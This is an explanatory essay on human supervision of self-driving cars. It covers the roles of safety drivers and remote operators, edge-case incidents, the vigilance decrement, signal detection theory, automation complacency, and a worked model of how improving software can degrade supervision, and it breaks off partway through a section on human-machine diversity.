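# Human supervision of self-driving cars: the demands on safety drivers and the problem of rare events

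## The people who supervise self-driving cars and what they are asked to do

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose computers steer, accelerate and brake using data from its cameras and other sensors. Engineers call the hardware and software that do all the driving, within set conditions, an automated driving system. Companies test these cars on public roads, and in several American and Chinese cities passengers already ride in them with nobody at the wheel. People still supervise the cars because the software sometimes fails. A supervisor is anyone who watches or assists a self-driving car and may intervene, whether from inside the car or elsewhere. An intervention is anything the supervisor does to override, correct or guide the driving software.

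The most familiar supervisor is the safety driver, a company employee who tests or operates the car from the driver's seat, with full use of the steering wheel and pedals. At Wayve, a British developer of driving software, an early shift in London runs from 6.30 in the morning to 3.30 in the afternoon, and a late one ends at 11.30 at night. In its job advertisement, *Vehicle Safety Operator*, Wayve asks for at least eight years' driving experience and a health check. Royalty Hospitality Staffing's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Driver* offers $21 to $27 an hour for similar work in Austin, Texas. The day there begins with safety checks on the car, and then the driver takes it out on the road, lets the system drive, and watches. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a Wayve car passing Westminster Abbey and Big Ben, through pedestrian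 crossings and construction zones, with the driver's hands in his lap and the wheel turning by itself.

Safety drivers occasionally have to take control. Eastern Eye's *Uber's robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride* describes a British journalist's first ride in Wayve's London taxi service. As the car was pulling away on a narrow side road, the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded, and the safety driver took control for a few seconds. Both job advertisements also list reporting to the engineers as a duty.

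How long a driver supervises the car without a rest depends on the employer. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. These drivers took regular breaks and typically drove for no more than an hour at a time. An earlier American job advertisement, which NZ Herald quoted in about 2019, sought someone who would operate a vehicle alone for six to eight hours a day and was "able to sit still for long periods of time".

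### Other supervisors, in the car and elsewhere

Many people supervise driving software without being paid for it. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that they include private drivers whose cars hold their lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. He stresses that the software need not warn of a problem, and that the driver is supposed to notice it and take over. Nobody selects these drivers for the task, and the training they get is whatever came with the car.

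A safety monitor is an employee who rides in a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, and watches the software, sometimes from the passenger seat with limited controls. Unlike a safety driver, a monitor who cannot reach the steering wheel may be able to stop the car but cannot swerve around a cyclist.

People away from the car fill the remaining two roles. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a review of the terminology, distinguishes the roles by drawing on a standard from SAE International, an engineering association. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a driverless car that has met a situation it cannot manage, and the car goes on driving itself. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. Some acts fall between the two, such as ordering a safe stop or releasing a halted car to continue its trip. In *Remote Assistance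 or Remote Driving* (2025), remote monitoring alone means observing the car's behaviour and diagnosing faults without being able to take over the driving. Usage varies, and the SAE standard, for example, allows a "remote" driver to sit inside the vehicle, provided that the person is out of the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls.

### Who must watch the road

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The boundaries that matter most for the supervisor are those between Levels 2 and 3 and between Levels 3 and 4. Up to Level 2, a person must watch the road the whole time, however well the software drives. At Levels 3 and 4, the system does all the driving under certain conditions. A Level 3 system may hand the driving back, so a person must be ready to take over, whereas a Level 4 system must get the car to safety on its own when it cannot continue.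 A Level 5 system has the same ability on any road and in any conditions.

These duties apply to finished products, and they differ for cars still being tested. The drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed worked with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, yet their main responsibility was to judge constantly whether the car could cope and to take over before a danger arose. Chinese rules at the time required a human supervisor in every car on public test, whatever its level. In practice, the safety driver of a Level 4 prototype does the same thing as the owner of a Level 2 car. Koopman argues that an onlooker can hardly tell the two apart, because the difference lies in what the manufacturer declares the system to be. That declaration has legal weight, since many American states regulate only Levels 3 to 5. California treats Tesla's ride service in the state as an ordinary chauffeured one because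 every car has a human safety driver, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

Each system also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to drive, such as daylight on well-marked motorways. Koopman objects on practical grounds to making the supervisor enforce these limits. Lane markings fade and haze thickens into fog gradually, so a person at the wheel cannot know when the cameras will stop working reliably. He wants the system itself to prevent operation outside its domain.

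A takeover occurs when a person in the car resumes control. A disengagement is a recorded event in which either the person or the software switches automated driving off. The two often coincide, as they did for 23 of the 26 Chinese drivers, whose systems shut down once the driver took control. But software can also disengage on its own, and a remote assistant can intervene many times in a day without a disengagement. Disengagement counts therefore cover only one kind of intervention and leave out every failure that nobody noticed.

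A car that cannot continue its trip safely should seek a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. The Level 4 cars in the Chinese study did something similar, such as pulling over, and did not actively hand control to the driver. How safe the stop is depends on where the car stops, and a kerb on a quiet street is safer than a motorway lane.

### Edge cases

An edge case is a rare situation that the developers did not prepare the driving software for, or that the software handles badly. Three examples from 2026 involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo suspends all driverless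 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports both incidents. In San Antonio, floodwater washed a Waymo off a road, and the company recalled vehicles in May (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026).

A competent human driver would find none of these situations puzzling. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, as saying that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway and still, many times, fail to understand the context. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles pointed to similar incidents on 18 May, and that in June Waymo had recalled 3,900 cars over a software fault that could take them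 into closed construction zones. Waymo said that its recent construction-zone encounters in California caused no collisions or injuries. A situation that one car rarely meets will occur repeatedly in a fleet of thousands, but any one supervisor may never see it.

### Three jobs

Companies ask supervisors to catch failures that nothing has flagged, answer requests from the car, and produce corrections that the software can learn from. Each job demands a different kind of attention, and one person may have to do more than one at once.

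Catching unflagged failures takes unbroken attention. The supervisor has to read the road as a driver would and also predict what the software will do. Andrew Dykman, who supervised shuttles for the American start-up May Mobility, told the NZ Herald that this was a heavier mental load than driving, "because you're thinking about what the car [will] do". Yet supervisors have almost nothing to do with their hands, and they have little time to recover from a lapse in attention. Koopman estimates that a normal drive can become a fatal crash within a few seconds, while a person who has mentally tuned out can easily need tens of seconds to understand the situation again. Carscoops reported on a video in which a Tesla safety driver dozed until a warning chime woke him. The passenger who posted it said the driver had fallen asleep at least three times on the trip.

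An assistant who answers a car's requests for help does not have to watch an uneventful drive, because the request directs attention to the problem. But the assistant joins in the middle of a scene, sees it through the car's sensors, and has to understand it before replying. Some replies are trivial and some are not. Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* gives the examples of deciding whether a robotaxi may go past a stopped school bus and whether a traffic light is red. Robotaxi companies have told a US senator that the computer remains in charge of safety throughout, but Koopman replies that someone who makes such decisions is performing part of the driving task. Assistants can also help only with difficulties that the software detects, so a car whose software classifies a closed lane as open sends no request.

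The supervisor's third job is to help improve the system. Wayve's advertisement includes providing "real-world driving examples" to train its software, and the Chinese companies had their engineers analyse the record of each takeover for defects in the system. The driver therefore has to attend to the quality of the evidence as well as to the road, which means considering when to act and what exactly went wrong.

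Safety drivers are asked both to prevent crashes and to help engineers find the car's faults, and these jobs can conflict. An early takeover is safer but shows the engineers less because it cuts the car's mistake short. Chu and colleagues found that one driver's employer wanted staff to take over more slowly so that the car's abnormal reaction would be visible, while another driver's manager insisted that they act as soon as anything felt wrong. Drivers said that in an emergency they ignored such guidance and grabbed the wheel. CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026) reports that a dismissed supervisor alleges in a lawsuit that Tesla's safety monitors are instructed not to intervene until the last possible second because the company then gets more data.

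When a safety driver acts early, engineers may not learn whether the software would have made a mistake, as happened with the van in London. Wayve said afterwards that the driver had made the decision and that the company was confident the software would have handled the situation by itself. Wayve may be right, but nobody saw what the car would have done next. Even so, it would have been unreasonable to want the driver to wait.

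### Who is supervised, and how, in late 2026

Waymo carries passengers with no staff aboard. It has about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. When California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere but, Kelety reports, kept testing on freeways with "trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel", meaning safety drivers. Motional, a smaller competitor backed by Hyundai, had carried Uber customers in Las Vegas with a person at the wheel since March. On 2 December, Motional and Uber announced rides without one.

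Tesla's use of safety staff varies by location. It opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with staff in the cars and began to withdraw them in January 2026. Cars full of safety monitors then accompanied the unmonitored ones, according to the headline of Hurd (2026), *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'*. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to run without safety monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). When the service reached San Antonio in November, Tesla did not specify whether staff would ride along (UA.News, *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*). In California, every car still has a safety driver.

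Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater, has no steering wheel or pedals, so it cannot have a safety driver on board. It began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*) and in Dallas on 19 November (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*). If its software fails, a person can only steer it remotely.

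Uber and Wayve opened their London robotaxi service on 3 September with authorisation for 15 cars, all with a safety driver, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. The supervisors are licensed Uber drivers with special training, according to Ziady's *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (2026). They can take the wheel or brake, and the companies need further government approval before they can remove them, as Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver* explains. The drivers were still in the cars in late November, and Wayve has set no firm date for removing them. Kaity Fischer, a vice president of the company, told Ziady that the supervised rides would let it build "a strong track record" first. Waymo has also been using safety drivers in London. Its public service there is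 not expected before 2027, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026).

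## Theory: why watching a reliable machine is hard

A takeover succeeds only if the supervisor looks in the right place, notices that something is wrong, understands what it means, decides to intervene, and acts in time. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 77% of the time.

Looking is the easiest step of supervision to check afterwards. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had been looking away from the road. Supervisors also look away for good reasons, such as checking a mirror or the screen that shows the car's plans.

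A person can look straight at something and fail to notice it. Supervisors have to notice changes inside the car as well as outside. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people using Tesla's Autopilot on English public roads for about 40 minutes each. One driver took both hands off the wheel and for 15 seconds missed a dashboard message to put them back. When a tone sounded, the driver seemed confused, and took hold of the wheel only after a safety driver in the passenger seat stepped in.

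In the same study, four of the 12 drivers at some point believed that Autopilot was on when it was off. One of them wanted to see whether the car would leave the main road by itself, and switched Autopilot off with a small movement of the wheel without realizing it. The driver's hands then hovered over the wheel while nobody was steering.

A supervisor who understands the danger still has to decide whether to act, because the car may respond by itself. The supervisor then has to reach the controls, choose whether to brake or steer, and do so well. All of this may have to happen within a few seconds.

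Some psychologists reject the idea of a one-way chain from the senses to action. Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2017), in *Great expectations*, argue that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and reacts when the prediction is wrong. A driver who follows another car at a steady distance expects its image to stay the same size. If the image grows, the driver can accept that the gap is closing, or brake until the prediction is true again. The five steps are still useful for finding where an intervention went wrong, but on this view they are not independent. What supervisors expect of the car affects where they look, what they notice and how long they wait to intervene.

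### The vigilance decrement

In the Second World War, British airmen searched their radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were trained and had strong reasons to try hard, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

Mackworth built a task that reproduced the tedium of watching a radar screen and little else. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Only one movement in a hundred was therefore a signal.

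People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments confirmed the pattern many times, usually with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

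Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline in performance. Participants who rested for 30 minutes after the first half-hour recovered completely. Others waited for a telephone call while they watched, which made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. Showing a third group a display of an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, with a warning to expect more signals there, made no difference.

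People also detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent, when they come at regular intervals, and when they always appear in the same place. Dangerous software failures are rare and irregular and can appear anywhere in the scene, which makes them harder for supervisors to detect. When people do not know where a signal will appear, they concentrate on the most likely places, which helps with familiar faults but does little for edge cases.

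Chinese safety drivers typically worked for an hour at a stretch, about twice as long as the vigilance decrement takes to develop. But the curve of that decline is an average, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals seldom follow it closely. A schedule of breaks based on the average will therefore suit some drivers better than others.

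### Too little to do, or too much

Psychologists have two main explanations for the vigilance decrement. On the underload account, watching for rare events is boring, so the mind gradually wanders. On the overload account, continuously telling signals from non-signals is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them.

The overload account fits watchers' reports that the task is demanding and stressful. Grier et al. (2003) take such reports as a sign that processing resources decline, rather than alertness in general. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early versions of the underload account, which blamed falling arousal, could not explain why an undemanding task should be so tiring. Later versions, based on mind-wandering, explain this better.

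Experiments on task difficulty support both sides. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks produced a steeper decline, and others in which people did worse with an easy task than with two tasks at once. One experiment found a decline at both low and high load but none in between, though not all attempts to repeat that result have succeeded.

Nobody has clearly defined the resources that the overload account relies on. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, note that the brain's energy use barely changes when a person takes on a task, so a fuel tank running empty is a poor analogy. The effect of Mackworth's telephone message is also hard to explain this way, because encouragement should not restore exhausted resources, though people may have been holding some back. Some researchers therefore think that capacity stays constant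 and that people unconsciously weigh the task against more rewarding uses of their attention. Rewards do improve performance, but only briefly.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. If underload is the main problem, supervision will be worst on a quiet motorway with software that has not failed for weeks, and every improvement in the software will make supervision harder. Giving the supervisor a relevant task should help. If overload is the main problem, supervision will be worst in dense traffic, where a car about to make a mistake looks much like a car driving normally. Rest and clearer displays should then help, and an extra task should do harm.

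The underload and overload accounts may both be right, at different hours of the same shift. Chong and Baldwin distinguish passive fatigue, which comes from monotony, from active fatigue, which comes from sustained mental work. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) suggests that quiet sectors fit the underload account and information-rich monitoring fits the overload account. A shift in London probably includes both conditions, and a remedy for one could make the other worse.

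### Why an alert supervisor also misses rare dangers

Signal detection theory shows why a person who is neither tired nor bored, and who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, will still overlook many rare dangers.

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb and has not yet slowed down. The supervisor forms an impression of how dangerous this is. Dangerous events usually give a stronger impression than harmless ones, but not always. The supervisor intervenes whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Intervening in a dangerous event is a hit, and failing to do so is a miss. Intervening in a harmless event is a false alarm.

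Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the supervisor can tell harmless events from dangerous ones. It is the distance between the average harmless impression and the average dangerous one, in standard deviations. The usual model assumes that both sets of impressions are normally distributed with the same spread. The criterion is independent of sensitivity, so two supervisors with the same sensitivity can behave very differently because one waits for stronger evidence.

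Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that produces the most correct decisions. Measured from the midpoint between the two averages, it is

c = ln(share of harmless events ÷ share of dangerous events) ÷ d′

Suppose a supervisor has a sensitivity of 3, which is high. If half of all events are dangerous, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the best criterion lies at the midpoint, 1.5 standard deviations below the average dangerous event. The supervisor then catches about 93% of the dangers and interrupts about 7% of the harmless events.

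If 1% of events are dangerous, the same rate as the signals on Mackworth's clock, the ratio of harmless to dangerous events is 99. Its logarithm is about 4.6, and dividing by 3 puts the criterion 1.53 standard deviations above the midpoint. The average dangerous event lies at almost exactly that point, so the supervisor catches only about 49% of the dangers. The supervisor also raises a false alarm on roughly one in 800 harmless events.

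The supervisor sees as well as before and is following the rule that produces the fewest errors. If 100 out of 10,000 events are dangerous, the strict criterion leads to about 51 misses and 12 false alarms. The midpoint criterion would lead to 7 misses and about 660 false alarms, about ten times as many errors in total.

Misses and false alarms should not count equally when a miss can kill someone. To weight them, one multiplies the ratio in the formula by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the ratio becomes 99 × 1/99 = 1, the criterion returns to the midpoint, and the supervisor again catches 93% of the dangers, but makes about seven needless interventions for each justified one.

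Misses have to be weighted more heavily as danger becomes rarer. If one event in 10,000 is dangerous and a miss and a false alarm are treated as equally bad, the best criterion gives a hit rate of about 6%. Restoring the hit rate to 93% means treating a miss as 9,999 times worse than a false alarm, which may well be reasonable when the miss is a fatal crash and the false alarm is a needless touch on the brake. But supervisors rarely see a miss do harm, because the software usually recovers or another road user gets out of the way. They see the effects of false alarms every day, in jolted passengers and spoiled test runs, so experience tends to push the criterion up. Employers also influence the criterion. The Chinese manager who wanted drivers to act as soon as anything felt wrong was asking for a low one, and the company that wanted slower takeovers was asking for a high one.

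According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, many studies of the vigilance decrement found that watchers became more reluctant to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Their ability to tell signals from other events seemed to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events.

This conclusion is uncertain. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms and a loss of sensitivity should increase them, so researchers need false alarms to tell the two apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that classic vigilance tasks produce hardly any. In the example above, an ideal watcher of Mackworth's clock would raise only one or two false alarms in 20 minutes. Hemmerich and colleagues add that recent studies also find lapses, moments when attention fails altogether, which a different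 criterion cannot prevent.

If supervisors have only become too strict about what counts as a signal, instructions and training could help. People who practise with frequent signals later detect more of them, even when signals become rare. But Mackworth's warning about the danger zone had no effect, so telling people to expect trouble is probably not enough.

Signal detection theory simplifies driving by treating each event as a single judgement. On the road, the evidence improves while the supervisor waits, but the time left to act on it shrinks, and a correct decision made too late counts as a miss.

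### Laboratory tasks and real driving

A review in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation* (Cabrall, 2019) tested how much drivers' tasks have in common with classic vigilance experiments, such as those in which people watch a pointer. Cabrall and two colleagues listed 18 features of these experiments, including rare signals, frequent irrelevant events and a long duration, and looked for them in 69 tasks from research on drivers. Tasks that consisted of normal driving shared on average 36% of the features, while tasks outside normal driving, such as responding to an added signal, shared 64%. The first figure may be too low, since the publications left 46% of the features of the driving tasks unspecified.

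According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and calls the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. He thinks experimenters create the problem by forcing people to watch something they have no reason to care about. One study seems to support this, since radiologists reading mammograms, where the stakes are real, did not become less sensitive to signs of cancer over time.

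Part of the reply is that supervising a car resembles laboratory tasks more than driving does. Cabrall's review itself concludes this, because the person has less and less to do, the signals become rare and subtle, and the response is urgent. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite studies of automated driving in realistic settings, in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events over time.

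Hancock's own explanation fits the safety driver rather well, because an employer imposes the watch and sets its length. Mammogram screening is a weaker parallel, because a radiologist actively searches each image and can usually spend longer on a doubtful one, whereas a safety driver cannot slow down the traffic.

The theory is harder to apply to city streets. Hemmerich and colleagues use the word vigilance only for situations such as a long, straight highway with little traffic, and describe rush-hour driving as sustained attention, a more intense activity. Watching the pointer is therefore more like supervising a motorway test than supervising a Wayve car as it passes Westminster Abbey. But a busy scene may not protect the supervisor from lapses. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals less well when harmless events come faster, even when the proportion of signals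 stays the same. In a city the car handles one pedestrian after another correctly, and the supervisor has to check each time.

### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because the system seldom fails. It can build up over weeks, whereas the vigilance decrement sets in within a single drive. A complacent supervisor may be inattentive from the first minute of a shift. Chong and Baldwin link complacency to overestimating what the automation can do.

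Someone who checks a system a thousand times and finds it right every time sees no benefit from checking and has other uses for the attention, so checking less is not simply laziness. But one person's experience is a small sample, and a minor event can change their trust sharply. One of the drivers Banks and colleagues filmed received a false collision warning about a car waiting in a turning lane and left Autopilot off for the rest of the trip.

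*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the wider problem of supervising automation, mainly in industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. This makes the operator's job harder, because the easy parts have gone.

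A supervisor who stops paying attention can lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around, understanding it, and foreseeing what will come next. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has only minimal information. A driver who planned around a cyclist a moment ago knows that the cyclist is now hidden behind the bus, while an inattentive supervisor sees only a bus. A remote operator joining the scene starts with even less, and Royal Holloway's *Situation awareness for remote operators of automated vehicles* (2021) adds that remote operators cannot feel the car move and may see everything with a delay.

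Skill also decays without practice. Bainbridge noted that experienced plant operators make few, smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again, and has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally. The first people to monitor an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, but their successors will not have. Wayve gets the skills of that first generation by hiring experienced drivers. Safety drivers' skills probably decay more slowly than plant operators' do, since many safety drivers presumably drive their own cars. But ordinary driving gives little practice in emergency manoeuvres, and none in taking the wheel from software that is already making a mistake.

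Bainbridge was most pessimistic about monitoring. Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge argues that after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens, which makes it "humanly impossible" to catch unlikely faults this way. The clock experiments support a slightly weaker claim, because accuracy declined but did not collapse. Bainbridge's practical recommendations do not depend on the stronger claim. They are that alarms should do the monitoring, automatic systems should fail obviously, and the response should be automatic where failures develop within seconds. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

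The obvious fixes have problems of their own. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing them. Artificially raising the failure rate would keep operators alert but destroy their trust in the system. The more successful the automation, the less practice operators get, so the best systems may need the most operator training.

Bainbridge argues that if engineers install a computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no good way of checking its decisions. This applies less well to cars, because the human is often the better judge in an edge case. Anyone can see that a lane full of cones is closed. Supervisors in these cases lack mainly time and readiness, and they may also be unable to tell what the software has detected until the car fails to slow down.

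### Seeing the hazard and trusting the car

Supervisors can see a hazard clearly and still fail to intervene because they expect the car to deal with it. This is called an expectation mismatch, and it has led some drivers to hit obstacles on a test track.

Engström and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A driver expects a safe gap, so a stationary vehicle growing larger in the windscreen contradicts that expectation and prompts braking. A supervisor has seen the car brake for such vehicles hundreds of times, so the same sight fits the supervisor's expectation that it is about to brake. The sign of failure is that the car does not start braking when it normally would, and an absence is hard to notice. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres for every second the supervisor waits for it to brake.

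Expectation mismatch differs from complacency as people usually picture it, because the supervisor may be watching diligently and know exactly where the obstacle is. The mistake is about the software, so a camera that tracks the supervisor's gaze would not detect it. Paying more attention would not necessarily help either if the supervisor keeps interpreting the scene in the same way.

Knowing the system's weaknesses should help a safety driver, but only with faults that somebody has already found. A driver who has heard that the software misreads closed lanes will be ready to brake at the first cone, but may trust the car more everywhere else. In an unfamiliar situation, the driver has to either wait to see whether the car will handle it or intervene without knowing.

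## Calculation: how rarely a supervisor meets a dangerous failure

How often a safety driver faces this choice depends on how often the software has a dangerous failure, a mistake that would end in a crash if nobody corrected it. Software that is good enough for public roads seldom fails in this way. Simple arithmetic shows how long supervisors wait between dangerous failures and how hard it is to find out whether they would catch them.

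### The long tail and the curse of rarity

A fairly small number of common driving situations account for nearly all the miles driven. The rest form a very long list of situations that each occur seldom, which engineers call the long tail. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on building driving simulations from dashcam videos, gives examples: debris or animals on the road, temporary lane closures, a vehicle on the wrong side, snow and glare. Several of these often occur together. Because every extra hour of driving consists mostly of common situations, examples from the tail become more and more expensive to collect.

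New situations also add to the long tail of rare events. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, mention electric scooters, which nobody foresaw and which are missing from many of the data sets used to train detection software. Software trained on those data sets would generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think the difficulty is that dangerous events are very rare and that describing a driving environment takes a vast number of variables, including the weather, the road and the behaviour of everyone on it. They call this combination the curse of rarity. They think that talk of a long tail misplaces the difficulty, because the shape of the distribution is not essential. The number of variables matters because there are many kinds of dangerous event.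 A child running out from behind a van and a lorry shedding its load on a wet bend are both dangerous, but software trained on examples of one learns little about the other.

A neural network learns slowly from rare events, and more data does not easily fix this. The network trains on batches of examples. After each batch, the training procedure estimates which small change to the network would have improved the results, and makes that change. If one example in a million is dangerous and each batch has 1,000 examples, only about one batch in 1,000 will contain a dangerous example. Nearly all the changes then have nothing to do with danger, and the few that do each depend on a single dangerous example.

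Liu and Feng compare an estimate that uses every example with one that sets the contribution of ordinary examples to zero. They prove that both are right on average, but that the first has at least 10^r times the variance of the second, where r is the rarity of dangerous events, defined as minus the base-10 logarithm of their share. For one event in a million, r is 6, so the variance is at least a million times greater.

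The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, which is most plausible once the software has mastered ordinary driving. It also assumes that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is dangerous, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible at the start of training. These two conditions may seldom hold together, so the factor of a million is better read as a warning about the scale of the problem than as a measurement.

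The theorem suggests training on dangerous events alone, but someone has to identify them first. Liu and Feng's 2022 draft, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, adds that the software has to learn not only from crashes but also from near misses in which the car did the right thing. As cars become safer, these useful examples become rarer. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) still describes the curse of rarity as a major obstacle to fully autonomous driving.

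Rare failures can also happen in ordinary situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand, and conclude that testers should not concentrate on edge cases alone. Unusual miles could still be more dangerous than ordinary ones. If 99% of miles were ordinary and 90% of crashes happened on them, the unusual miles would be about 11 times as dangerous. But a supervisor who relaxes on ordinary streets and concentrates at roadworks may be least attentive where most crashes happen.

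### Two rates multiplied

A supervised car crashes when the software fails dangerously and the supervisor does not correct the failure in time. The share of dangerous failures that the supervisor does not correct in time is the miss rate. Hence

crashes per mile = dangerous failures per mile × miss rate

This product is central to the model of road-testing risk that Koopman and Osyk use in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They treat the car and its supervisor as one system and point out that the two rates are not independent, because a person supervises less well when the software fails less often.

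Suppose the software fails dangerously once in 1,000 miles and the supervisor misses 1% of the failures. The car then crashes once in 100,000 miles. If engineers improve the software so that it fails once in 10,000 miles, but the supervisor comes to trust it and misses 20% of the failures, the car crashes once in 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

A better system makes the pair less safe whenever the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In this example, failures became 10 times rarer, but misses became 20 times more likely. If the miss rate had risen to 10% instead, the pair would have been as safe as before the software improved.

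A supervisor who starts by missing 1% of failures can get at most 100 times worse, because the miss rate cannot exceed 100%. Software that is more than 100 times better therefore makes the pair safer even if the supervisor misses every failure. The risk is greatest when the software's reliability is intermediate. Koopman has drawn this as a hypothetical curve with a "valley of degraded supervision", where the software fails too often to be safe alone but too rarely to keep the supervisor alert. The table continues the example, with the working time between failures at an average of 25 mph.

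| Dangerous failures | Driving time between them | Assumed miss rate | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 40 hours | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 400 hours | 20% | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 4,000 hours | 50% | 1 per 200,000 miles |
| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 40,000 hours | 80% | 1 per 1,250,000 miles |

For comparison, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, gives human drivers a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 530,000 miles. On the assumptions in the table, only the software in the last row, together with its supervisor, does better.

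All the miss rates in the table are invented, and only experiments can replace them with measured ones. Signal detection theory predicts that an ideal watcher will adopt a stricter criterion as danger becomes rarer, but this would not by itself make the pair less safe. In the earlier example, the watcher goes from missing 51% of dangers to missing 94% as dangers become 100 times rarer, so the number of misses still falls steeply. The pair becomes less safe only if the supervisor starts out very good and then deteriorates sharply, which is more like what one would expect from complacency or sleep.

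Supervision is still useful in this example. In the second row, the supervisor prevents four crashes out of five, and without that person the car would crash every 10,000 miles. A company therefore should not relax its supervision just because the software has improved. Koopman calls doing so intuitive but dangerously wrong, and thinks that training and attention checks probably need to become stricter as the software moves from immature to moderately mature.

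### What a single miss rate leaves out

An average miss rate can hide the fact that some failures are much harder to catch than others. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied this problem in cancer screening, where people examined X-ray films with the help of a computer, in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. They asked whether the person and the computer tended to fail on the same films, since a second reader is of little use if it overlooks the same tumours as the first.

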